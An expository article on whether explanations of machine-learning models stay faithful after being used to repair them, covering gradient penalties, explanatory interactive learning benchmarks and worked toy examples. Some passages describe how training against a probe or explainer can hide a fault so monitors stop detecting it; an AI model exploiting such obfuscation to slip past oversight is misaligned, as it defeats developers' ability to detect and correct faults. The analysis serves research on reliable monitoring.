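# Do explanations of an AI agent stay true after they are used to repair it?

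## Policies, explanations and what can go wrong after a repair

Explanation-based repair means finding out what a trained machine-learning model bases its decisions on, then using that finding to change the model. Engineers do this with image classifiers, game-playing agents and language models. For instance, if they notice that a classifier responds to the background of a photograph instead of the object in it, they can remove the background, add a rule, choose new training examples, or penalise the model for using the wrong pixels. The explanation described the model before the change, so it may not describe the changed model. The method that produced the explanation may also no longer work on the changed model.

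### Policies and training

An agent is a program that acts in a sequence of steps. At each step it receives a state, a description of its situation, and picks an action. The environment then gives the agent a new state and a reward, a number that scores what just happened. The reward added up over time is the return. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick an action in each state. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) writes the policy as π(s) = a when each state leads to one fixed action, and as π(a|s) when the policy gives every action a probability.

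In most current systems the policy is a neural network, a formula with a very large number of adjustable weights. Training sets the weights by gradient descent, which reduces a loss, a measure of how bad the network's outputs are. The training program calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this many times. For a classifier, the loss compares the outputs with labels that people have supplied. Reinforcement learning has no labels for the right action, so the agent tries different actions, and training makes those that led to a higher return more probable. A language model can also be treated as a policy, with the text so far as the state and the next piece of text as the action.

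Neither kind of training specifies how the model should reach the right answer, so the model can learn to use any feature that predicts it. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the class the model had to predict. A model that learns such a pattern scores well until it is tested on new patients. A repair is any change to a model meant to remove a fault of this sort.

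### Explanations and explainers

An explanation is a statement, map, rule, score or text that describes what a model's decision depends on. An explainer is the method that produces it. The two can fail separately. The cases below involve six kinds of explainer.

An input gradient measures how much a model's output would change if one input feature, such as the brightness of a pixel, increased slightly. Computing this for every feature gives an attribution, a score for how much each feature contributed to a decision. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) use these gradients both to explain a model and to correct it.

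LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also produces attributions, but does not need access to the model's internals. Ribeiro and colleagues remove random parts of one input, such as words in a text or patches of an image, and record the model's output for each altered copy. They then fit a weighted sum to those outputs, in which the copies closest to the original count most.

A distilled decision tree is a set of yes-or-no questions that imitates a policy, and people can read its rules directly. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) build one in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* by letting successive trees play and recording what the original network would have done in each state they reach. They retrain the tree on the growing record, with extra weight on states where a wrong action does the most harm.

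Critical time steps are the moments that decided how an episode went. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a method that trains a second network to substitute random actions wherever this reduces the reward only slightly. The critical steps are those where substitution would reduce it a lot.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property, such as deception, from a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear version. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but this is generally not evidence that the model uses it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026).

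A chain of thought is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, so the answer can depend on it. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) therefore distinguishes whether an explanation reflects how the model decided from whether the answer causally depends on the written reasoning. A justification that the model writes after answering cannot have caused the answer, though it may reflect how the model decided.

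Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what drives the model's decisions. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They argue that human judgement cannot measure faithfulness, since anyone who could tell how the model decides would not need the explanation. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation approximates the model and so loses information.

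Researchers rely on proxies to test whether an explanation is faithful, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes, because nobody can observe a model's decision-making directly. One common proxy is erasure, which deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the decision changes. With agents, researchers disturb the features or time steps that the explanation marks and measure how much performance drops. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a simpler standard, that someone who has read a faithful explanation should be better at guessing the model's answers to similar questions. None of these tests shows that the model works well, since a faithful explanation of a classifier that relies on a shortcut would name that shortcut.

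### Five uses of an explanation in a repair

What happens to an explanation after a repair depends partly on how the repair used it. Some uses put more pressure on the explainer than others, meaning that training more strongly favours a change in the explainer's output, whether or not the agent's decision changes.

The mildest use of an explanation is for diagnosis only. An engineer reads the explanation, fixes the data or labels by some other means, and never feeds the explainer's output back into training. Repeatedly retraining until the explanation looks right still puts a little pressure on the explanation, because it selects for models whose explanations look good.

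Explanations can also help people decide which inputs to remove. Ribeiro and colleagues had people delete words that LIME had highlighted, then retrained the text classifier without them. A deleted word has no influence on the new model, so an attribution of zero for it is true, and the repair creates hardly any pressure towards false explanations. However, retraining favours remaining features that can substitute for the deleted word.

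Some engineers leave the network unchanged and enforce a rule at run time. Cheng and colleagues describe a look-up table of states with corrected actions. If the current state is in the table, the agent takes the corrected action; otherwise it follows its old policy. Because the network doesn't change, an explanation of it stays as true as it was. But that explanation no longer covers the whole agent, since some actions now come from the table.

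An explanation that marks critical time steps can guide what the agent should practise. Engineers restart training from the marked states and keep the reward the same. The agent gains nothing by changing what the explainer would mark, so training affects the explanation only indirectly, by changing the policy's weights. A time step that decided the game for the old policy may not matter to the new one.

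The heaviest pressure comes when the explanation becomes a term in the loss or reward. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, give the usual form for classifiers:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss measures how far the explainer's output is from what a person has marked as relevant, and λ sets the weight of this loss. A model can lower the loss either by no longer using the wrong feature or by using it in a way the explainer does not detect, and the formula does not distinguish the two. Dembinsky and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its usefulness once people optimise for it.

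*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (MacDermott, 2025) uses a numerical example to show how much the outcome can depend on whether a developer checks models with a signal or trains on it. Suppose that 10% of training ideas produce an aligned model, roughly one that behaves as its developers intend, and that a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Out of 1,000 models, 90 of the 100 aligned ones pass, and so do 90 of the 900 misaligned ones. A developer who discards each model that fails and tries another idea until one passes therefore ends up with an aligned model half the time.

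If the developer puts the test into the loss instead, MacDermott expects the figure to fall back to about 10%. In this set-up, every misaligned model that fails the test has weights close to those of an equally misaligned model that passes. MacDermott acknowledges that the drop is a judgement about where gradient descent would go, while the 50% follows from the numbers. Checking also helps much less when the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they pass only twice as often as the others, a pass raises the chance of alignment to 2%.

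*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, objects to dividing signals neatly into ones for training and ones for checking. It holds that some signals are better used in the training loss and others better kept for checking. On this account too, what developers leave out of training determines how well they can measure the result, which is the reason for a held-out check, a test of the repaired model that played no part in the repair.

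### A robot that goes by the paint

Suppose that a delivery robot has to enter the door with the correct room number. In training, every correct door happened to be red and no other door was. The robot computes

score = 0.8 × (red paint) + 0.2 × (correct number)

where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent, and it enters when the score exceeds 0.5. On the training doors the policy is perfect, because the score is always 1 or 0. The fault appears only when paint and number come apart. A red door with the wrong number scores 0.8, and the robot goes in. A plain door with the correct number scores 0.2, and the robot passes it. In fact the number never affects the decision, since 0.2 is too little to lift a plain door over the threshold and a red door is over it already.

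Different explainers all trace the fault to paint, but their outputs differ. The input gradient of the score is 0.8 for paint and 0.2 for the number. LIME, fitted to the robot's yes-or-no decisions, gives paint a weight of 1 and the number a weight of 0. A distilled tree has a single split, on whether the door is red.

A repair now moves the weights to 0 and 1, so the robot enters every door with the correct number and no others. This changes the truth value of only some statements about the robot.

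| Statement | Weights 0.8 and 0.2 | Weights 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The robot enters every red door | True | False |
| Changing the number never changes the decision | True | False |
| Paint counts for four times as much as the number | True | False |
| The robot enters only doors with the correct number | False | True |
| The robot enters red doors that have the correct number | True | True |
| In training, every correct door was red | True | True |

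The statement about red doors with the correct number stays true because both policies act the same way there. The statement about training stays true because it concerns the data, which the repair did not change. Both policies also earn full reward on the training doors, so neither the fault nor the repair could have been detected from training reward.

### Four outcomes and how to tell them apart

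In a clean repair, the fault is gone and a fresh explanation correctly shows this. The engineer reruns the input gradient on the new robot and gets 0 for paint and 1 for the number.

A stale explanation is one that was true of the model before the repair but not after it. The robot may be identical to the one in the clean repair, but the engineer still relies on the old report, which puts paint at 0.8. The explainer works correctly, so running it again solves the problem. Barez and colleagues describe the same hazard in models that keep changing after deployment, where an earlier evaluation describes an earlier version of the model.

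Staleness is harder to spot with probes, because people fit a probe once and then keep using it. Training can change how a model internally encodes a concept (representation drift), and the old probe may then misread the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) discusses cases where an existing probe fails but a newly fitted one can recover the information. An outdated probe can also miss a remaining fault. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports harmful behaviour that persisted after an unchanged probe stopped detecting it, though newly fitted probes still could.

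Obfuscation means that the fault persists but the signal that used to reveal it no longer does. Suppose the robot's sensor measures redness on a scale from 0 to 1, and the repair penalised the input gradient for paint. Training could satisfy the penalty by making the 0.8 switch on abruptly at a redness of 0.5. The gradient would then be 0 at a fully red door or a plain one, because a tiny change in redness would alter nothing there, but the robot would still enter every red door. LIME would reveal the fault in this case because it removes the paint completely, so a fault can be hidden from one explainer and visible to another.

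In a displaced fault, the explanation is true but the model now relies on a correlated feature. For example, the correct doors in training might also have had brass handles. The engineer removes the paint input and retrains, and the new robot puts 0.8 on the handle and 0.2 on the number. It ignores paint but still enters the wrong doors. Ribeiro and colleagues saw something similar in a classifier that labeled newsgroup posts as Christian or atheist, partly by words in the message headers. With the headers removed, it used the names of prolific posters.

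Telling these outcomes apart requires separately varying the features that appeared together in training. Dembinsky and colleagues do this for image classifiers with pictures that contain a randomly chosen shortcut, pictures of the object alone and pictures of the shortcut alone. The equivalent for the robot is to repaint doors, swap handles and put the correct number on a bare door.

| Outcome | Fresh gradient for paint | Repaint a door | Shuffle paint and handles among the doors |
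|---|---|---|---|
| Clean repair | 0 | Same decision | Enters only correct doors |
| Stale explanation | 0 (old report: 0.8) | Same decision | Enters only correct doors |
| Obfuscation | 0 | Decision changes | Enters some wrong doors |
| Displaced fault | 0 | Same decision | Enters some wrong doors |

The fresh gradient for paint is 0 in every row, so an engineer who looked only at that figure would declare all four robots repaired. The gradient for the number would offer a clue, because after obfuscation or displacement it is still 0.2, too little to get the robot through a door. That would look odd in a model with two or three features but could easily go unnoticed in one with a million. The shuffling test can also miss faults, since it covers only the features that somebody thought to shuffle. If nobody had noticed the brass handles, the displaced fault would look like a clean repair until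 the robot reached a building with different handles.

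## Penalising a classifier for using the wrong features

Right-for-the-right-reasons training adds a term to a classifier's loss that penalises large input gradients on features a person has marked as irrelevant. Ross and colleagues introduced it in 2017, and many later methods keep the design but replace input gradients with another explanation method. Researchers have had nearly a decade to test whether such a penalty changes a model's decisions or mainly its explanations.

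### The mask and the loss

The method starts with a mask, A, which has one row for each training example and one column for each input feature. A person sets A_nd to 1 if feature d should not matter for example n, and to 0 otherwise. Because each example has its own row, the mask can mark a shortcut that appears in a different place in each image. Rows that nobody fills in stay at 0 and add nothing to the penalty.

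Training then minimises a loss with three parts:

loss = right answers + λ₁ × right reasons + λ₂ × weight size

right answers = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log pₙₖ

right reasons = Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd × ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log pₙₖ)²

weight size = Σᵢ θᵢ²

pₙₖ is the probability the model gives class k on example n, yₙₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, x_nd is the value of feature d, and the θᵢ are the network's weights. The first part is the usual loss for a classifier, which falls as the correct class gets a higher probability. To compute the second part, the program adds up the logarithms of all the class probabilities, measures how fast that sum changes with each marked feature, and squares each rate of change so that increases and decreases count equally. The third part is a standard penalty on large weights.

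Ross and colleagues used log probabilities in the penalty because they worked best in practice, and the two-class case suggests why. If a feature changes the log-odds of a class at rate s, the probability p of that class changes at rate p(1 − p)s. This is only about 0.01s when the model is 99% confident, even if the feature caused that confidence. The sum of the two log probabilities changes at rate (1 − 2p)s, which is −0.98s at the same confidence, so the penalty still acts on examples that the model classifies confidently.

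The penalty shrinks only the gradients on irrelevant features. Ross and colleagues considered rewarding large gradients on relevant features instead, but a model can rightly have small gradients far from its decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradients should be.

Developers normally choose a weight such as λ₁ by accuracy on a validation set, but this can fail here because a model that uses a shortcut will score well if the validation set contains the same shortcut as the training data. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the first two parts of the loss are about equal, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. A value ten times too large or too small made little difference. With a far larger value, the network did not learn from the labels and did no better than guessing.

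Ross and colleagues assume that if explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, making them match expert knowledge should correct the behaviour too. They support this by showing that gradients and LIME mostly picked out the same words and pixels. But that comparison used ordinary models, and the method needs gradients to stay faithful while training directly changes them. As with the robot's redness sensor, a gradient of zero does not prove that the model ignores the feature. Testing the model on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer provides better evidence.

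### Three datasets with two ways to be right

Ross and colleagues tested the penalty on data where more than one rule gave the correct label. The simplest data were toy images of 5 × 5 coloured pixels. In one class, the four corners always had the same colour and the three top-middle pixels all had different colours. In the other class, neither was true. Without a penalty, the network learned the corner rule every time. When they used the mask to penalise gradients at the corners, the large gradients moved to the top-middle pixels. This took about 1,000 images with the corners marked, or 5% of the data, but 50 were enough if every training batch included some of them. With intermediate settings, the network learned a mixture of both rules. The evidence that the network switched rules comes from the gradients, which the penalty acted on directly.

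On the second dataset, Iris-Cancer, Ross and colleagues checked the network's behaviour. They joined 100 records of iris flowers to 100 records from a breast cancer dataset, so that either part of the combined record could predict the label. The network reached 92% accuracy on test records, but only 81% when they removed the four Iris features. Input gradients revealed this dependence, but LIME identified only one important feature, which came from the cancer part. When they penalised the network for using the Iris features, its accuracy was almost the same with and without them, as one would expect if it had stopped relying on them.

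Decoy MNIST is the dataset that later researchers have reused most. Each image is a handwritten digit with a 4 × 4 grey square in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images, the shade of the square is 255 − 25 × the digit, so it reveals the digit. In the test images, the shade is random. The unpenalised network scored 99.6% in training and 55% on the test, compared with 98% and 96% for the same network on ordinary digits. Masking the squares returned test accuracy to the level for ordinary digits.

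In his thesis, *Training Machine Learning Models by Regularizing their Explanations*, Ross (2018) concludes that the penalty "actually changes why our model makes predictions". The conclusion is sound for these squares, since a network that still relied on their shade would have made many more errors. But this was a favourable case, because the experimenters planted the shortcut themselves, knew where it was in every image, and could mask it without covering any of the digit.

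### Finding another rule without a mask

When nobody knows which features are wrong, Ross and colleagues fill in the mask automatically with a procedure they call find-another-explanation. They train a network without a penalty and compute its input gradients on every training example. In each example, they mask the features whose gradients are at least 67% as large as the largest one, then train another network with a penalty on those features. They add the features with the new network's largest gradients to the mask and repeat until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing. An expert then picks the network with the best explanations.

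On the toy images, the first two networks used the two rules and the third did no better than guessing. This is some evidence that the penalty stopped the third network from using either rule, although Ross and colleagues warn that they had to make the penalty so strong that the accuracy figure may be misleading. On Decoy MNIST, one repetition restored normal test accuracy, but by the last repetition some networks had started using the grey squares again. The procedure therefore produces candidate networks, and someone who understands the task still has to choose among them.

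It can also miss rules that exist. Ross gives the example of two classes of points on a plane, one in the upper right quarter and the other in the lower left. Either a vertical or a horizontal line would separate them, but the first network draws a diagonal one. Both features then have large gradients everywhere, so the mask immediately covers everything and the penalty no longer favours one rule over another. Ross's remedy is to train the networks simultaneously.

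### Six methods on the same data

Explanatory interactive learning (XIL) adds a person to this process. The model predicts a label for an example and explains the prediction, the person corrects the label or the explanation, and training uses the corrections before the next round. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes XIL's main target as a correct prediction with a wrong explanation, which correcting labels cannot fix.

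According to *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2022), the original version was CAIPI, which has no explanation term in its loss. It adds counterexamples to the training data, which are copies of an image with the same label but different content in the part that a person marked as irrelevant. The person uses the explanation to decide what to mark, but changing the explanation alone does not lower the network's loss.

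*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares counterexamples with five methods that change the loss. Right-for-the-right-reasons training (RRR) uses input gradients. RRR-G replaces them with GradCAM, a coarse heat map that weights the features in an image network's last convolutional layer by their effect on the predicted class. RBR uses influence functions, which estimate how changing a training example would change the model. CDEP uses contextual decomposition, which splits the output into the part due to a marked region and the rest. HINT also uses GradCAM, but rewards attention to the right region, whereas the other four penalise attention to the wrong one.

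Friedrich and colleagues simulated the person with ready-made masks for every training image and ran each method five times. They used Decoy MNIST; DecoyFMNIST, a version of it with clothing instead of digits; and ISIC19, about 21,000 photographs of skin lesions, some with coloured patches next to the lesion. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Explainer | Use of the mask | Decoy MNIST | DecoyFMNIST | ISIC19 |
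|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | – | – | 78.9 | 58.3 | 88.4 |
| RRR | Input gradient | Penalty | 98.8 | 89.4 | 88.1 |
| RRR-G | GradCAM | Penalty | 97.4 | 78.6 | 88.4 |
| RBR | Influence functions | Penalty | 99.1 | 87.6 | 80.3 |
| CDEP | Contextual decomposition | Penalty | 97.1 | 76.7 | 87.9 |
| HINT | GradCAM | Reward | 96.6 | 58.2 | 87.7 |
| Counterexamples | Any | New images | 98.9 | 87.7 | 87.5 |

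A network that never saw a grey square scored 98.8% on the digits and 89.1% on the clothing, so RRR removed the whole effect of the shortcut on accuracy in both. Counterexamples removed nearly all of it. HINT worked on the digits but had no effect on the clothing. These results are probably a little optimistic, because Friedrich and colleagues chose the penalty weights by accuracy on the test images, where the squares carry no information about the class. A developer dealing with a shortcut in real data may not have such images.

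Most of these runs used the mask from the start of training, so they prevented a fault more than they repaired one. In a separate experiment, Friedrich and colleagues let a network learn the shortcut for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) before switching on each method. The network then recovered with every method except CDEP and RBR. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply and then rose.

### Checking with an explainer that training did not use

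Accuracy can reveal a shortcut only if the test data break it. Friedrich and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the forbidden region an explanation highlights, which they call the wrong-reason score. They discard negative attributions, rescale the rest to run from 0 to 1, and count a pixel as active if it exceeds a threshold, such as the average over all the test explanations. The score is then

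wrong-reason score = active pixels inside the mask ÷ all pixels inside the mask

If 4 of the 16 pixels in a grey square are active, the score is 25%. Friedrich and colleagues computed it with input gradients, GradCAM and LIME for every model, so most of the scores come from an explainer that took no part in the repair. These are the results for Decoy MNIST, in per cent:

| Method | Input gradient | GradCAM | LIME |
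|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

RRR reduced the score to zero on input gradients, the explainer used in its loss, but more than half of the original LIME score remained. RRR-G shows the same pattern with GradCAM. Friedrich and colleagues call this overfitting to the internal explainer. They add that scores on the other explainers also improved, so the methods affect more than the explainer they train on.

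The scores of 13.3 and 32.1 might mean that the network still used the grey square in a way its gradients did not show, or that GradCAM and LIME highlight corners that hardly matter to the network. Test accuracy favours the second reading, because it was as high as if the squares had never been there. The counterexamples, altered images that taught a network to disregard the squares, also support it. Training on them does not penalise any explanation, yet it left about the same GradCAM and LIME scores as RRR did. The network trained this way still scored 7.3 on input gradients, so part of RRR's drop to 0.0 probably reflects the penalty on the gradient itself rather than a further change in decisions.

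Judging HINT's repairs by the GradCAM score alone would have led to the wrong conclusion on both datasets. On the digits, HINT raised accuracy by nearly 18 points while the score got worse, rising from 38.7 to 46.8. On the clothing, the score improved from 34.8 to 27.8, but accuracy did not improve.

### Better explanations of skin images, same accuracy

On ISIC19, the explanations improved but accuracy did not. RRR halved the wrong-reason score on input gradients, from 33.2 to 16.6. RRR-G cut the GradCAM score from 35.2 to 0.9, yet accuracy was 88.4% before and after. Friedrich and colleagues take the lower scores as proof that the methods are useful even when accuracy does not change. The figures are equally consistent with a model whose heat maps changed while its decisions stayed the same.

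Friedrich and colleagues removed the images with patches from their main test set, so it could not show whether the repaired models still used the patches. But their supplement compares two test sets that have the same malignant lesions and differ in whether the benign lesions have patches. The unrepaired model scored 93.0% with patches and 88.4% without, a gap of 4.6 points. The gap was 6.1 points after RRR and 3.9 after RRR-G. They read such gaps as a sign that the models still use the patches to some extent. The benign images may differ in other ways too, so this measure is imperfect, but it gives no sign that the large changes in the explanations came with equally large changes in behaviour.

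When Friedrich and colleagues inspected the repaired RRR model with GradCAM, they found that it responded to dark corners in some of the photographs, a shortcut they had not known about. They present this discovery as a strength of the method, and it is a good argument for explaining a model again after every repair. But the shortcut may also be a displaced fault, like the robot's switch from red paint to brass handles. The heat map can't show whether the model relied on the corners all along or started to when training penalised it for using the patches. Test accuracy couldn't show this either, because nobody had removed the images with dark corners.

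### Masks that mark nothing relevant

If a repair works because of the information the explanation gives about the model, it should fail when the mask is meaningless. Friedrich and colleagues tested this with arbitrary masks, which were small rectangles at the top or bottom edge of the image that touched neither the digit nor the grey square. They also tried empty masks and masks that covered half of the square. The table shows the change in test accuracy on Decoy MNIST, in percentage points.

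| Method | Correct mask | Half the square | Arbitrary mask | Empty mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | +19.9 | +19.6 | +3.3 | +1.0 |
| RRR-G | +18.5 | +9.5 | −4.2 | +1.8 |
| RBR | +20.2 | +17.2 | −22.1 | +1.5 |
| CDEP | +18.2 | +17.9 | +17.8 | +3.5 |
| HINT | +17.7 | +17.7 | +4.1 | −0.4 |
| Counterexamples | +20.0 | +6.7 | +0.3 | +0.2 |

CDEP gained almost as much from arbitrary masks as from correct ones. On the clothing images, it gained 12.2 points from arbitrary masks and 18.4 from correct ones. Friedrich and colleagues conclude that CDEP fails a basic sanity check. The gain in accuracy was real, but it is not evidence that CDEP used the information in the mask. Its penalty, which they weighted at 1,000,000, may have restrained the network in some general way that happened to make the shortcut harder to learn. RRR and counterexamples lost most or all of their gain when the mask was arbitrary,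 which supports the intended account that they work by using the information in the mask.

When the mask covered only half of the square, the other half still revealed the digit, yet RRR did almost as well as with a full mask. The penalty must therefore have affected more than the pixels it covered, perhaps because a convolutional network applies the same filters across the whole image. Counterexamples did much worse, because every altered image still contained half of the shortcut.

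### Plausible explanations and stubborn decisions

Earlier work tested whether a penalty could stop a classifier from using a planted grey square. More recent work mostly tests whether the explanation and the decision change together, and often they don't.

*Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) studied classifiers that judge whether a review is positive or negative. The researchers trained the attention weights in the network's top layer, a measure of which words that layer draws on, to match the words that people had marked as reasons. They scored how well this and other explainers ranked the marked words above the rest, where 100 is perfect and 50 is chance. Training raised the score of the attention weights from 35.6 to 78.6, but the score of DecompX, which traces each word's contribution through the whole network, rose only from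 57.5 to 57.8. Accuracy on reviews from other sources still improved slightly, so that gain did not seem to come from greater reliance on the marked words.

Ferreira and colleagues then forced the match on attention rollout, an explainer that combines attention from every layer. This time DecompX rose to 81.3, a sign that the classifier really was relying more on the marked words. But its F1 score, which balances missed cases against false alarms, fell by about 1.5 to 3.3 points on each of the five test sets, so the classifier evidently needed more than people's reasons for a label.

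Dembinsky and colleagues ran the most thorough test on images. They pasted items of clothing onto photographs and added a shortcut, which was either a coloured square, a background that went with the type of clothing, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the correct class in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images. Two of their methods used input gradients in the loss. One penalised attribution outside the clothing, and the other matched the attribution map to the clothing's outline. Another method used the same outlines to show the network extra images of the clothing alone.

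When the shortcut became random, the attribution methods raised average accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points, although they increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points. Training on the clothing alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It helped most against the squares and backgrounds, which the outline separates from the clothing, and less against the tint, which covers both the clothing and the background. The improvement in the repaired models' explanations varied across six explainers. It was about as large for SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which also use gradients, as for the explainer used in training, but smaller for LIME and two other methods that do not use gradients.

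These gains are much smaller than the 20 points that RRR achieved on Decoy MNIST, and the design of the penalty may be part of the reason. Ross and colleagues penalise the size of the gradient on marked features. Dembinsky and colleagues first rescale each attribution map, so their penalty depends on the share of attribution that lies outside the clothing. Suppose the gradients add up to 3 outside and 1 inside, so that 75% lies outside. If the inside total rises to 9, the share outside falls to 25%, although the model is as sensitive to the background as before. Their penalty was also sometimes a hundred times smaller than the classification loss, whereas Ross and colleagues recommend keeping the two closer in size. On this second point, Dembinsky and colleagues reply that even small penalty weights shifted the explanations and that larger ones added little.

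Dembinsky and colleagues also tested faithfulness by erasure, removing pixels in two orders. If an explanation is faithful, the prediction should change quickly when the highest-ranked pixels are removed first and slowly when the lowest-ranked are. Their score adds up the difference between the two curves, with most weight on the early steps. In one case, with the coloured square at 95% and all their training methods combined, the training appeared to work. Accuracy rose, the model did better on clothing alone and worse on the square alone, and the explanations moved to the clothing. But faithfulness fell across the explainers. They suggest that training had changed the explanation more than the behaviour, so the new explanation exaggerated how much the fault had shrunk.

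However, pressure on the explainer cannot fully account for the drop in faithfulness. Training on the clothing alone, which puts no explainer in the loss, also lowered faithfulness for all six explainers when the shortcut was a background at 95%. A model that relies on one small square may be easier to explain than one that has learned the shape of a shirt. If so, a genuine repair could also lower the score.

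The problem is harder with photographs of people, because nobody adds the shortcut deliberately and no test set is free of it. *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) used counterexamples, RRR and the two combined to make a classifier base its predictions on the person rather than the surroundings. The explanation overlapped more with the person than before in 18 of the 22 set-ups, but accuracy rose in only two. Counterexamples produced the largest overlap, but accuracy fell from 74.6% to 66.1%.

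A drop like that is hard to interpret. The surroundings probably predict gender in the test photographs too, so a model that stopped using them could lose accuracy because the repair worked. It could also have become worse at recognising people. Testing it on photographs with swapped backgrounds would distinguish these two explanations. The test set has only 257 images, so a difference of two or three points could easily be chance. The RRR scores have another weakness, because Satriani and colleagues computed them with the same explainer they had used in training. For counterexamples they used GradCAM, which was not part of the loss.

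### Penalties that are harder to satisfy

*One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL* (2023) proposes training against several explainers at once to address overfitting. It again finds that the improvement appears mainly on the explainers included in the loss. Adding more explainers removes some ways to satisfy the penalty without changing the decision, but leaves fewer for an independent check.

*Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) also penalises the input gradient, but over a set range around each training example. Its method, R4, varies the marked features within that range and penalises the largest gradient it can find. Finding the true maximum is impractical for large networks, so the paper offers three approximations. One tries random variations, another searches for the worst case step by step, and the third calculates an upper limit on the gradient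 across the range.

They judged the models by their behaviour, including accuracy in the group of examples where each model did worst. On Decoy MNIST, this worst-group accuracy was 22.4% without a penalty, 85.4% with RRR and 94.7% with the upper-limit version of R4. On ISIC skin images, RRR raised it from 51.7% to 63.0% but lowered average accuracy from 82.0% to 72.5%. Ghitu and colleagues found that RRR had made the network insensitive to the relevant parts of the image as well as the marked ones. The random version of R4 improved both measures, reaching 78.2% in the worst group and 87.3% on average. So a penalty on explanations can change decisions about real skin images, and the average accuracy that Friedrich and colleagues reported may not have been sensitive enough to detect such a change.

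The upper-limit version also comes closest to meeting Ross and colleagues' premise. If the limit is low enough, changing the marked features within the range cannot alter the prediction much, so the explanation and the behaviour must agree within that range. The guarantee does not cover larger changes or shortcuts that nobody marked.

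## How a feature can leave the explanation and still affect the decision

After a repair, a low attribution is weaker evidence that a network ignores a feature. Ordinary training does not reward low attributions, so a low score suggests that the network ignores the feature. Once the attribution is in the loss, training favours any network that scores low, even one that relies on the feature. Suppose that every network that ignores a feature has a low attribution for it, and so do 5% of the networks that rely on it. A low score is then 20 times as likely from a network that ignores the feature as from one that relies on it. If a penalty lowers the score in both kinds of network, a low score is equally likely from either and no longer helps to tell them apart. Most repairs fall between these extremes, because penalties often change decisions too.

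How much the evidence weakens depends on how easily a network can lower a feature's attribution while still using the feature. A linear model cannot do this. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) proves that, for a linear readout, several attribution penalties reach zero exactly when the readout ignores the penalised concept. A linear readout is a weighted sum of a network's activations plus a constant. Its slope is the same everywhere, so the slope at one point determines how the output responds to any change. Neural networks compute curved functions, whose slope can vary from point to point even with a single feature.

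### A decisive feature with a tiny gradient

Take a classifier with one feature, x, which is always 0 or 1, such as whether a photograph has a watermark. The probability it gives to class 1 is

p = sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

A larger k makes the classifier rely more on x. The most direct measure of this reliance is the change in p when x switches from 0 to 1. The input gradient is the slope of p at the data points, kp(1 − p). Ross and colleagues penalise a third measure, the slope of the summed log probabilities, which is k(1 − 2p).

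| k | Change in p when x switches | Gradient of p at x = 0 or 1 | Gradient of summed log probabilities at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.42 | −3.05 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.07 | −9.87 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.00000008 | −40.00 |

As k increases from 4 to 40, reliance on x becomes almost total, while the gradient of p falls nearly to zero. The curve is steep only around x = 0.5, where there are no data, and a larger k makes it flatter at x = 0 and x = 1.

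A penalty on the gradient of p could therefore make the fault worse. The gradient peaks at about 0.45 when k is just above 3, so a classifier that starts at k = 4 can lower the penalty by relying more on x. Penalising the gradient of the summed log probabilities avoids this, because that gradient keeps growing with k.

### Zero gradient by every measure

Log probabilities help only if the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), have a slope at the data points. In the example above, the log-odds are a straight line, k(x − 0.5). But a network can also learn log-odds that stay at −3 for every x below 0.4, rise steeply, and stay at +3 for every x above 0.6. These are flat at 0 and 1, so the gradients of the probability, the log-odds and the summed log probabilities are all zero there. The penalty is then zero too, however large its weight in the loss, even though switching x from 0 to 1 moves p from 0.05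 to 0.95.

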